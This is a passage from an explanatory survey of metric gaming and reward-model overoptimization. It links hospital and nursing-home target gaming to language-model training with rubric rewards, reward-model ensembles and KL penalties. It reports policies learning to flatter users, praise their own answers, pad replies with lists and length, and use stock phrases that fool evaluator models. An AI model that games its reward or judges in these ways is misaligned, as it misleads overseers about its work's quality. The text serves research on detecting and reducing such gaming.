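The angle can mislead when one task makes another easier. Budde gives an example in which only the first of two tasks matters, but the measure rewards both equally. Judging by the angle, the manager would get half of the possible surplus, but the manager can get three quarters because some work on the second task is worth doing to make the first easier. If the worker dislikes risk strongly enough, this distorted measure works better than an undistorted but noisier one. A manager should therefore look at how staff spend their time as well as at the formula.

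### Fifty kinds of targets and one star rating

In 2001, England's Department of Health began publishing a yearly star rating for each health service organization. The rating combined about 50 kinds of targets into a single score, using a few "key targets" and a wider scorecard of other indicators. Managers whose organizations scored badly faced public shaming and a greater risk of losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood collected the evidence up to 2004 in the 2006 article that also proposed random visits.

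Reported waiting times fell sharply. In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 percent did. Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only 40 percent in 1999–2000. After this became a key target for the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 percent. By March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list for planned hospital admission had waited more than a year, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. A general improvement in British health care would not explain this difference.

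Patients reported a smaller improvement than the official figures showed. In a survey for 2002–03, 69 percent said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department, although official figures put 139 of 158 hospital trusts at 90 percent. By 2004–05 the survey figure was 77 percent and the official one 96 percent. Some patients may have misjudged their waits, but consistent errors would not explain the eight-point rise. Waits probably did get shorter, but by less than the official figures suggested.

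The ratings were much less informative about treatment. Bevan and Hood cite a study by Rowan and colleagues that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the clinical quality of its adult critical care. There were many targets, but they covered clinical quality poorly. Death and readmission rates were among the few relevant indicators, and they are hard to interpret without adjusting for how ill the patients were. The study shows only that patients could not judge critical care by the stars, not whether the ratings made that care worse.

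At least one hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to incident forms, 25 patients lost their sight over two years because of these delays, and the true number was probably higher. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this displacement. Dozens of other indicators could not prevent it because none covered follow-up appointments.

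Staff also gamed the targets by changing the data or the definitions. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The share of emergency calls logged as life-threatening ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent across services. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they could be seen within four hours of coming in. Auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 and deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three.

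Much of the data came from the organizations that the government was rating, so further indicators from the same source could have shared the same error. Manheim similarly notes that testing more subjects doesn't stop pupils who cheat on all the tests. In *Does Performance Monitoring Work?* (2002), Burgess, Propper and Wilson suggest basing targets on data that staff cannot alter, such as crime reported in the British Crime Survey for police forces and illness recorded in household surveys for health bodies. But they found little quantitative evidence from UK public services outside health that performance monitoring of any kind had improved outcomes, so their suggestion was an idea to try.

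### Self-reported and inspected nursing homes

The US government's five-star ratings for nursing homes combine inspection results with data that the homes report themselves. State inspectors visit each home and record its failings, which set the starting point for its overall rating. A home can then gain or lose stars for its staffing and for quality measures, such as how many residents have pressure sores. When the ratings began in 2008, homes reported their own staffing and supplied the resident assessments used for the quality measures. Since 2018 the staffing figures have come from payroll records, which are harder to invent.

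The government awards inspection stars on a curve within each state, with five stars for the top 10 percent of homes and one star for the bottom 20 percent. The average inspection rating would therefore stay level even if every home improved, so a rise in self-reported stars alone does not show that homes gamed their reports. A fair comparison needs the failings that inspectors recorded, or a measure of residents' health that does not come from the homes.

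Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018), in *Winning at All Costs*, linked the ratings of nursing homes in California to their financial accounts. Higher ratings went with higher profits, which gave homes a reason to exaggerate, and the researchers concluded that some inflated their self-reported figures. They inferred this from patterns in the data, so an individual home could have had an honest reason for an unusual rise.

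### Rewards with several criteria

The closest counterpart in AI training is a composite reward, in which a developer scores an answer on several criteria and adds up the scores. Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to such rewards in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Wang and Huang assume only that a policy behaves as if it were dividing limited effort among the different qualities of an answer, not that it has working hours to divide.

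In Wang and Huang's model, a quality's effective weight is λr + (1 − λ)w. Here w is what the quality is worth to the developer, r is its weight in the reward, and λ is the degree to which the reward, rather than the developer's real aim, drives the policy. If the reward omits a quality, r is zero. Dividing the effective weight by w gives a distortion index, which a developer could estimate before releasing the policy. They prove that omitted qualities always have the lowest index and get no more effort than they should, and usually less.

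Suppose tone, accuracy and brevity are each worth 1 to the developer, λ is 0.5, and the reward gives a weight of 1.2 to tone, 0.9 to accuracy and 0 to brevity. The indices are then 1.1, 0.95 and 0.5. If effort is proportional to effective weight, tone gets 43 percent of it, accuracy 37 percent and brevity 20 percent, though each should get a third.

This example also contradicts Wang and Huang's claim that a measured quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort. Accuracy has an index below 1 here, but it gets more than its ideal third because the policy has taken effort away from brevity. The index is still useful for finding the most neglected qualities when they are equally valuable and equally easy to improve.

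Complete coverage becomes harder once a policy can use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, because a developer has to check how well the policy uses each tool and how well it combines them. If one pair of tools in five interacts, 10 tools create at least 19 qualities to check and 50 tools create at least 295. A developer who builds two checks per tool could cover nearly everything with 10 tools, but only about a third with 50. Wang and Huang conclude that coverage falls towards zero as tools are added, unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. Their conclusion assumes that each interaction needs its own check. One test of whether the finished program works could cover many interactions at once, at least for tasks with a testable result.

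### A composite is still one target

Adding up 50 indicators produces a single total, and staff and policies respond to that total. Every combination in the table above likewise amounted to a single arrow, but one arrow can still point closer to the goal than another. Manheim adds that gaming is harder when the components conflict, since a trick that raises one may lower another. Conflicting components also make loopholes harder for the designer to spot and may leave staff unsure what to aim for.

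When scores are added up, success on one indicator can make up for failure on another. A hospital could earn three stars while running what Bevan and Hood call a scandalously poor clinical service. Combining scores can also make the better performer look worse. Manheim describes school areas that serve every group of pupils better than other areas do but have a lower average, because they teach more pupils from groups that tend to score badly.

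A manager can rule out such trade-offs by setting a separate standard for each indicator and paying nothing extra for exceeding it. A caseworker who has closed enough files then has no financial reason to close more at the expense of accuracy. But standards also give people who are doing better than required a reason to slip back. Manheim's example is a legal limit on airline crews' hours, which airlines came to treat as a target, so some crews may now work longer than before. Standards also put pressure on people to make borderline cases pass. English ambulance records, for example, showed a suspicious spike in the number of responses at the eight-minute target.

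Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) apply thresholds to language model training in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained a small dialogue model on two reward components, which measured how closely a reply matched a reference reply and whether its intention suited the conversation. A separate automatic score, used as a stand-in for the true goal, improved as each component rose, but only up to a point. The turning points depended on how the two components were correlated, so a developer could not safely find each turning point in isolation.

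Their method uses these turning points as constraints. During training, each component's weight rises while the component is below its threshold and falls once the component passes it, so the policy soon gains nothing by pushing further. Ordinary training with fixed weights eventually worsened the evaluation score, which the constrained versions largely avoided. The method stops each component near its own peak on the distortion curve, which a single stopping point for the whole run might not do. But a developer has to measure the true goal, or something close to it, to find the thresholds.

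Rubric rewards divide the score more finely, using a list of criteria for each prompt. For a question about a child's fever, the list might include "gives the temperature at which to call a doctor" and "does not recommend aspirin". A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the damage from overoptimization comes from errors at the top of the scale, where the reward does not distinguish excellent answers from very good ones. A policy under strong optimization pressure produces mainly high-scoring answers, so errors in scoring poor answers matter little. The researchers wrote rubrics with more discriminating criteria by comparing strong answers from varied sources, and this substantially reduced overoptimization. It is like adding the indicator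 for correct decisions in the two-task example, because the new criteria covered differences that the old ones missed.

Policies can still game a rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) reports that policies learned to open with compliments to the user and to praise their own answers. The developers added a rubric that penalizes these habits, but such a fix works only for tricks that somebody has already noticed. A single language model also often judges all the criteria. If confident self-praise sways its verdict on one criterion, it may sway the others in the same direction, and adding more criteria would not remove that shared error.

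## Ensembles of reward models

A developer can train several reward models, have each score every answer, and combine the scores to depend less on any one model's mistakes. The combined score is the proxy used in best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The models in an ensemble often learn from the same comparisons and differ only in random details of training, such as the order of the data.

An ensemble works if its reward models make different mistakes. One of five models may overrate answers that end by thanking the user because of chance variation in its training. If the other four do not have this flaw, a policy gains little by thanking the user, but if all five have it, the ensemble rewards the trick as strongly as a single model would.

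### Combining the scores

Let R₁, …, R_J be the scores that the J members give to one answer. Researchers mostly use four rules:

- **Mean:** (R₁ + … + R_J)/J
- **Median:** the middle score once they are in order
- **Minimum:** the lowest score
- **Variance penalty:** mean − λ × variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean and λ sets the strength of the penalty

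Some researchers subtract the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The invented scores below show how four answers to the same prompt would fare with an ensemble of five reward models, if the sound answer were really the best.

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
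| Flawed, one member overrates it | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 4.1 | 1.30 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Flawed, three members overrate it | 0.4, 0.6, 2.0, 2.1, 2.4 | 1.50 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.16 |
| Flawed, all members overrate it | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

The mean cuts one member's error to a fifth of its size, but a large enough error still puts a flawed answer ahead of the sound one. The median protects against errors of any size as long as no more than two of the five members make them. The minimum rejects a flawed answer if at least one member does not overrate it. The variance penalty lowers the scores of answers on which the members disagree, and its success depends on λ. When λ is 0.5, the penalty is too small to reject the answer that three members overrate, but at 1 it would be large enough. None of these rules rejects the answer that all five members overrate.

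The stricter rules can also rank good answers too low. If four members score an excellent answer 3 and the fifth scores it 0.5, taking the minimum ranks it below a merely sound answer whose lowest score is higher.

Every rule except the mean also needs the members to share a zero point. That point is otherwise arbitrary, so one member could score every answer to a prompt ten points higher than the others and fit the data equally well. This would raise every mean by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. But the minimum would never use that member's score, and the variance would mostly measure the offset. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

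### A test with a simulated true goal

Coste and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty in their open version of the 2022 gold-model experiment. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters provided preference labels for pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on those labels. They also made a version of the data with 25 percent of the labels flipped, because human labelers often disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data with the same settings. The members differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data.

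The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter members and clean labels, all three rules ended with gold scores up to about 30 percent above the average for single reward models. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75 percent. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization in this range, but the mean did when labels were noisy.

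These percentages compare the scores at the largest n. Where the score with a single reward model peaked at a smaller n, stopping there could have achieved part of the gain without an ensemble. Few developers would draw 12,500 answers to one question anyway.

In reinforcement learning, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance among its scores reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty on KL divergence, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it over the 3,000 training steps without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to avoid overoptimization, which lowered the gold score considerably. With the ensemble, the developer could therefore let the policy move much further from its starting point.

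Disagreement among the ensemble members during training helps explain the result. When the policy trained on the members' mean score with noisy labels, the variance among the members grew about 2.5-fold, a sign that the policy was finding answers that only some of them overrated. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20 percent.

The gains persisted with larger proxies and with different amounts of data. A fourth member helped noticeably, but a fifth usually added little.

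### A test with human preferences

The members in that experiment all started as copies of the same language model, so they may have shared blind spots. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much this matters by repeating pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. They pretrained five models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times on the data for each task. A "pretrain ensemble" combined one member from each of the five pretrained models, while a "finetune ensemble" combined five members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

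On new comparisons from the same source, the 25 reward models for each task performed almost equally well. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on pairs of summaries averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models with different pretraining picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. Reward models also gave higher scores to winners picked by a model with the same pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the human data don't determine how to score unfamiliar answers, so the scores depend partly on accidents of pretraining.

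Most of the tests used human choices between summaries of Reddit posts or replies in a dialogue. For the summaries, a larger reward model compared the best-of-n winners with the initial policy's output.

| Proxy, 3 billion parameters per model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, average | 85.3% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0% |

The single model's summaries lost 14.7 percent of the comparisons. A finetune ensemble removed about a seventh of those losses and a pretrain ensemble about a third. The larger reward model was trained on the same human data as the proxies, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a separate Google language model, to judge the outputs. Ensembles again did better than single models on both tasks. Pretrain ensembles scored significantly higher than finetune ensembles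 on summaries but not on dialogue.

Reinforcement learning pushed the policies much further from their starting point. Policies trained on single reward models often went past the point where quality peaked, as did many trained on finetune ensembles. By the larger reward model's scores, policies trained on pretrain ensembles did so only when the ensemble members were the smallest size, 220 million parameters. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization, which suggests that the larger reward model's scores were too high because it shared the ensembles' training data.

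Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific ways that policies gamed the reward. In the human dialogue data, about 8 percent of answers were lists, and the share was roughly the same among preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning, it rose to about 50 percent for policies trained on three of the five individual members and for the policy trained on the whole pretrain ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the original post. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer chances to contradict its source. Ensembles helped little on that task, whichever way their members differed.

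In the summary data, people slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying. Every reward model in the ensemble could extend that slight preference to summaries far longer than those people had judged, so the models could agree on scores that no human comparison supports. The lists are harder to explain, because people showed no simple preference for them in the data.

### Why the conclusions differ

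Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles with a strict rule practically eliminate overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce it but do not stop some tricks. Their best-of-n results are compatible. Both teams found that ensembles beat single models, though Coste and colleagues drew many more answers per prompt than Eisenstein and colleagues, who drew at most 64. The two teams disagree mainly about reinforcement learning, where even Coste and colleagues also needed a KL penalty.

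The source of the labels probably matters most. If human labelers overrate lists, every member of the ensemble can learn the same bias. A test with a gold model cannot detect such a bias, as Gao and colleagues acknowledged. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random does not introduce one, because random flips favor no style of answer.

Coste and colleagues mainly tracked whether the average gold score fell, while Eisenstein and colleagues also counted lists and measured length. These extra measures can show a trick spreading before the average falls. Some questions call for a list, so a rise in lists doesn't prove harm, but a jump from 8 to 50 percent is hard to justify when people had not preferred lists.

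The studies also differ on the best combining rule. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually best or close to it, and that the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. But stricter rules did slightly better on summaries when the members were small. This fits with Coste and colleagues' results, where strict rules succeeded in main ensembles that had far smaller members and noisy labels. Strict rules seem most useful when each member is unreliable.

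### What averaging leaves behind

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much error an average removes when the members' mistakes are correlated. Suppose each of J members scores an answer at its true quality plus an error with variance s², and the errors of any two members have correlation r. The variance of the average contains J terms of s² and J(J − 1) terms of r·s², all divided by J². That gives

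s² × (1/J + (J − 1)r/J).

Dividing s² by this result gives the effective ensemble size, J/(1 + (J − 1)r), which is the number of independent members that would do equally well. Survey researchers have long used the same formula, because they learn less from ten interviews in one street than from ten spread across a city.

With J = 5 and r = 0.2, the variance of the average error is s² × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.36s², and the effective size is about 2.8. With r = 0.8, the variance is 0.84s² and the effective size is about 1.2, so averaging five reward models gives an error variance only 16% lower than that of a single model.

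| Correlation r | Variance of average error, J = 5 | Effective size, J = 5 | Effective size, J = 20 | Limit for any J | Expected disagreement, J = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20s² | 5.0 | 20.0 | none | 0.80s² |
| 0.2 | 0.36s² | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 0.64s² |
| 0.8 | 0.84s² | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 0.16s² |

Averaging an ensemble's scores can reduce the error variance by a factor of at most 1/r, where r is the correlation between the members' errors. The shared part of the error stays in the average however many members the developer adds. At a correlation of 0.8, going from 5 members to 20 lowers the variance only from 84% to 81% of a single model's.

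*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* is more encouraging. It proves that a policy trained on the mean of J reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward at a rate of 1/√J. But the proof requires the reward models to be independent draws whose scores average out to the true reward on every answer, which is the no-correlation case in the table. Changing the seed does not meet that condition. If a developer trained a thousand reward models on labels that favored long answers, their average would favor long answers too.

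A policy that selects answers for high scores will find the errors that remain. Afrin and Shihab consider best-of-n on the mean score, with K standing for the number of answers. They assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. The winner's score then exceeds its true quality by at most

√(2v log K)

on average, apart from any constant that the members add to every answer to that prompt. To prove it, they first show that the expected value of the largest of K errors is no more than (log K)/t + tv/2 for every positive number t. Choosing the t that makes this smallest gives the square root.

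The same argument limits the loss in quality. The winner can beat a better answer only if its error exceeds the better answer's by at least the difference in quality, and the gap between the largest and smallest of the K errors is at most 2√(2v log K) on average. The constant for the prompt doesn't affect this limit because it raises every candidate's score equally.

The bound stays the same if v shrinks as fast as log K grows, so a lower v allows a wider search. A single reward model with s² = 1 has the same bound at K = 10 as the five-member ensemble with r = 0.2 has at about K = 600. With r = 0.8, the ensemble reaches that bound at about K = 15, so five highly correlated members allow hardly any more search than a single model.

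The square root of log K grows at almost the same rate as the distance d on the distortion curve, so the bound describes the part of the gap that comes from selection on noise, not the fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to unfamiliar answers. Afrin and Shihab's bound covers an adaptive search only if the errors remain as well behaved as they were at the start, and they acknowledge that this condition can fail when the policy is training.

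### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that checking whether an ensemble's members agree cannot reveal the errors they share without further information or assumptions. Suppose all five members give an answer a score of 2. The answer's quality may be 2 and the members correct, or its quality may be 0 and every member 2 points too high. More generally, adding h to an answer's supposed quality and subtracting h from every member's error leaves every score unchanged, so no calculation from the scores alone can determine which version is true.

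Agreement among an ensemble's members can be misleading, as the last column of the table above shows. The expected variance among the members' scores is s² × (1 − r)(J − 1)/J. For J = 5, raising the correlation r from 0.2 to 0.8 reduces this variance from 0.64s² to 0.16s² but more than doubles the error in the average, so the ensemble whose members agree more is less reliable.

This limits what the variance penalty can do. It steers a policy away from answers on which the ensemble's members disagree, which is useful when one member has an odd flaw, but it has little effect on answers that all members overrate. Active learning has the same limitation when people are asked to label only the answers on which members disagree. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing answers this way did no better than choosing them at random.

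To measure a shared error, a developer needs an outside judgement of quality, but a mistake by the outside judge looks exactly like a shared error. If the judge rates a good answer 1 point too low, all five members seem to overrate it by 1 point. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside judges with unrelated errors. The developer measures each member's errors against both judges and keeps only the pattern that appears in both sets of measurements, so that the judges' mistakes cancel on average.

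This worked in simulation, but real judges may not be good enough. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families. The judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders. Reward models are most needed for these open-ended answers.

### How independent real models are

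Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether language models from different companies make different mistakes. The study used nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people.

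The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right when they agreed.

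The majority vote was correct on 72.0 percent of items, and the best single judge on 71.8 percent. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A developer may not know in advance which judge is best, so using a panel still somewhat reduces the risk of relying on a poor one. Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight. Even when the correct answers were used to set the weights, these methods closed no more than 11 percent of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would have achieved.

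*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten openly available models has an effective size of 3.5. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Treating the panel's votes as independent can also create false confidence. In repeated samples of 100 pairs of answers, a test that counted all 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result 79 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for a test that counted each pair once.

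These studies measure judgements on fixed sets of items, so no policy is optimised against the judges. Afrin and Shihab added a modest amount of optimisation by having five judges choose among 32 attempts by a small language model at each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing by the mean of all five scores gave a correct attempt for 10 percent of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than single judges managed on average. Over a third of the problems had at least one correct attempt. The ensemble reduced the overestimation of the chosen attempt's score more clearly than it improved the choice. No other rule for combining the scores did detectably better than the mean, but correct attempts were so rare that the test could have missed a moderate difference.

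### Training against several judges

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on school mathematics problems. The reward was based on the probability that a language model acting as evaluator gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. When the policy served as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, then collapsed after much longer training while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and call it the only logical conclusion.

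They then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators: the policy itself and three models from other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed eventually, because the policy had found stock phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. This is a stronger test than changing only the random seed, since the evaluators differed in design and training data. However, all four were fairly small, and larger ones might be harder to fool this way.

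Outside information worked better. In another experiment, the policy again judged its own answers, but Rentschler and Roberts put the true answer into the evaluator's prompt for a small fraction of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10 percent of the problems and declined only slightly at 1 percent. This fits Afrin and Shihab's proof that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. The method requires answers that somebody can check, which are available in mathematics but not in most conversation.

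An ensemble also takes more computation to run than a single model, since every member has to score every answer. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) try to get the benefit of several members from one reward model. They copy some of its layers into eight "experts", train them so that different experts handle different inputs, and average the experts' weights back into a single model. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model, this method generally reached higher gold scores than four-member ensembles using the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty. It also beat an older method that averages the weights of separately trained reward models.

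The merged model's gold score also peaked and then fell, which shows that some overoptimization remained, though the score stayed well above that of an ordinary reward model. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it could easily have missed errors that came from that data. In a separate test, an ordinary reward model of this size agreed with people on only 44.6 percent of pairs of helpful answers, which is worse than chance. The merged model's advantage over such weak models does not show that merging would help with better ones.

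### Covering more of the goal or measuring it again

An ensemble of reward models and a set of indicators both produce several scores that somebody has to combine, but they address different faults. Adding indicators helps when the proxy leaves out part of the goal, whereas adding reward models helps when the estimate is noisy, because each model estimates the same thing.

In the benefits office, a bonus on closed cases alone achieved 25 percent of the possible surplus once noise in the count was included. Five separate counts of the same closures, with independent noise, would raise this to 42 percent if the manager kept the total bonus at its best size. If the noise had a correlation of 0.8, the figure would be only 27 percent. No number of counts could exceed 50 percent, because none of them measures whether the decisions are correct. Adding a single indicator of correct decisions would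 achieve 50 percent, and more precise measurement could raise that towards 100.

If two reward models trained to predict the same human choices give one answer very different scores, at least one of them must be wrong, so the variance penalty makes sense. But two measures of a caseworker's performance can differ and both be accurate. A fast, careless caseworker can have a high closure rate and a low rate of correct decisions. Penalizing the difference would punish staff for an uneven record, even when a strong result on one measure makes up for a weak result on another.

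Using an ensemble is similar to adding indicators when the members learn from different information. A reward model trained on verdicts from people who check facts adds a new indicator, even if the developer calls it another member of the ensemble. Separate pretraining may have a little of this effect by accident, since each model has seen a different sample of text. But two indicators can behave like duplicate members if both come from records that the same staff can alter.

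A developer can find out which remedy is needed by having people check a sample of the ensemble's highest-scoring answers. If people reject answers on which the members' scores differed widely, a stricter combining rule or more varied members may be enough. If every member scored the rejected answers highly, adding members of the same kind will probably repeat the mistake. The developer then needs to add a criterion that the labels left out, or collect new labels for that kind of answer.

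## Weaker incentives, uncertainty penalties and distance penalties

A manager or developer who has no better measure can keep the existing one and reduce the pressure to score well on it. The benefits office could reduce its bonus for each closed case. A developer could penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point, or for giving answers whose scores look unreliable. Any of these may reduce real improvement as well as gaming, so it matters whether they flatten the distortion curve or only stop at an earlier point on it.

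### Paying less for the count

Pay is low-powered when it varies little with measured results, as with a salary and a small bonus. The argument for low-powered pay comes from the multitask model, in which a bonus for measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work. In the earlier case, closing £10 worth of files displaced £5 worth of checking. A full £10 bonus for each such batch would keep the caseworker closing files until the last batch took effort she valued at nearly £10, although the office gained only £5 from it after the lost checking.

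A smaller bonus puts less pressure on caseworkers to game the count of closures, but they also do less of the honest work that the bonus encouraged. The count is no more trustworthy than before at any given level of pressure.

### Relying less on data that people can change

Decision-makers also use counts to decide promotions, loans and search rankings, where they want an accurate judgement rather than more effort. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2022) shows that they should then give the data less weight than a statistical prediction would, even one that already allows for gaming.

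Suppose the manager of the benefits office wants each caseworker's grade to match their ability, and judges ability by closures. Let η be the number of closures a caseworker would record without gaming, which here stands for ability, and γ their readiness to game. Both are differences from the office average, unrelated to each other, with a variance of 1. The manager sets the grade at k times the recorded count. Because a higher k makes an inflated count more rewarding, the recorded count is η + kγ. The grade is therefore wrong by k²γ − (1 − k)η, and the average squared error is

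(1 − k)² + k⁴.

Before grades depend on closures, the count equals ability and the best prediction uses k = 1. Once the manager adopts that rule, staff inflate their counts, and the best prediction from the new data uses k = 0.5. Staff game the count less when k = 0.5, so the next estimate is 0.8. The one after that is 0.61, and the estimates eventually settle at 0.68. The error is smaller at k = 0.59 than at 0.68.

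| Rule | k | Best k for the resulting data | Error from gamed data | Error from poor use of the data | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore closures | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trust the old data | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimate until k settles | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Commit to a weaker response | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

At k = 0.68 the manager makes the best possible use of the data, so lowering k slightly barely reduces accuracy by itself. But it immediately reduces gaming, which makes the data better. In this example most of the benefit comes from allowing for gaming at all, and lowering k further removes only another 9 percent of the error.

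The manager has to keep to the weaker rule even though the data will always seem to justify a stronger one. With k at 0.59, an analyst would correctly report that 0.74 fits the current counts better, but a manager who switched to 0.74 would bring the gaming back. Competition makes the weaker rule harder to keep. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that underused credit data would lose out to rivals that used it fully, so keeping the weaker rule might require government intervention.

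The result also depends on people differing in how much they game. If everybody inflated their count by the same amount, the manager could subtract it. The model measures only how accurate decisions are. It treats gaming as producing nothing useful and ignores the burden on the people who do it, so a manager cannot use it to estimate how much honest effort would be lost with a smaller bonus.

### The KL penalty, term by term

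In training, the usual way to limit pressure is to subtract a penalty from the reward. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy is trained to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)).

The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under a fixed reference policy, usually the one training started from. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. β is the amount of reward deducted for each nat of divergence.

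A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and developers usually apply the penalty to each token. If β is 0.1 and the policy picks a token to which it gave a probability of 0.5 and the reference gave 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 5, or about 0.16. If the policy gave the token a lower probability than the reference did, the penalty is negative and slightly increases the reward. By contrast, the reward model's score usually arrives only at the end of the answer, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account.

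The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes this as updating a belief, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

The choice of β can therefore determine whether a trick becomes common. Suppose a flawed answer scores two points more than a sound one, but the starting policy is 1,000 times more likely to write the sound one. With β = 0.5, the flawed answer's odds rise by a factor of e⁴, about 55, and it appears around 5 percent of the time. With β = 0.2, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and it appears 96 percent of the time. The penalty works at β = 0.5 because the starting policy rarely wrote the flawed answer. It would suppress an equally rare but excellent answer with the same score just as much.

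A very large β also carries risks. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that once β exceeds a certain size, the penalty dominates the later stages of training and stops the expected reward from growing. At a β of 0.5, training could collapse.

### Stopping earlier or bending the curve

The main evidence that the KL penalty does not flatten the curve comes from the 2022 gold-model experiment, where the penalty affected the gold score only as early stopping would. Gao and colleagues also found that, at the same KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They therefore set the penalty to zero in their other reinforcement-learning experiments.

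Gao and colleagues trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which already limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself. This limit also slows the policy's drift from its starting point, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, though they did not know why.

Two later methods do seem to change the curve. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests periodically resetting the reference to the current policy, so that the penalty measures distance from there instead of from the original policy. In theory, two full rounds at the same β lead to the same best policy as one round at half of β, because each round multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β). In practice, resetting did better than either using a smaller β from the start or lowering β on a matching schedule.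 According to the paper, this is because the penalty keeps each round near the good region that the previous round found, while a lower β does not. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model that wrote summaries, more training between resets gave a better gold score for a given KL divergence.

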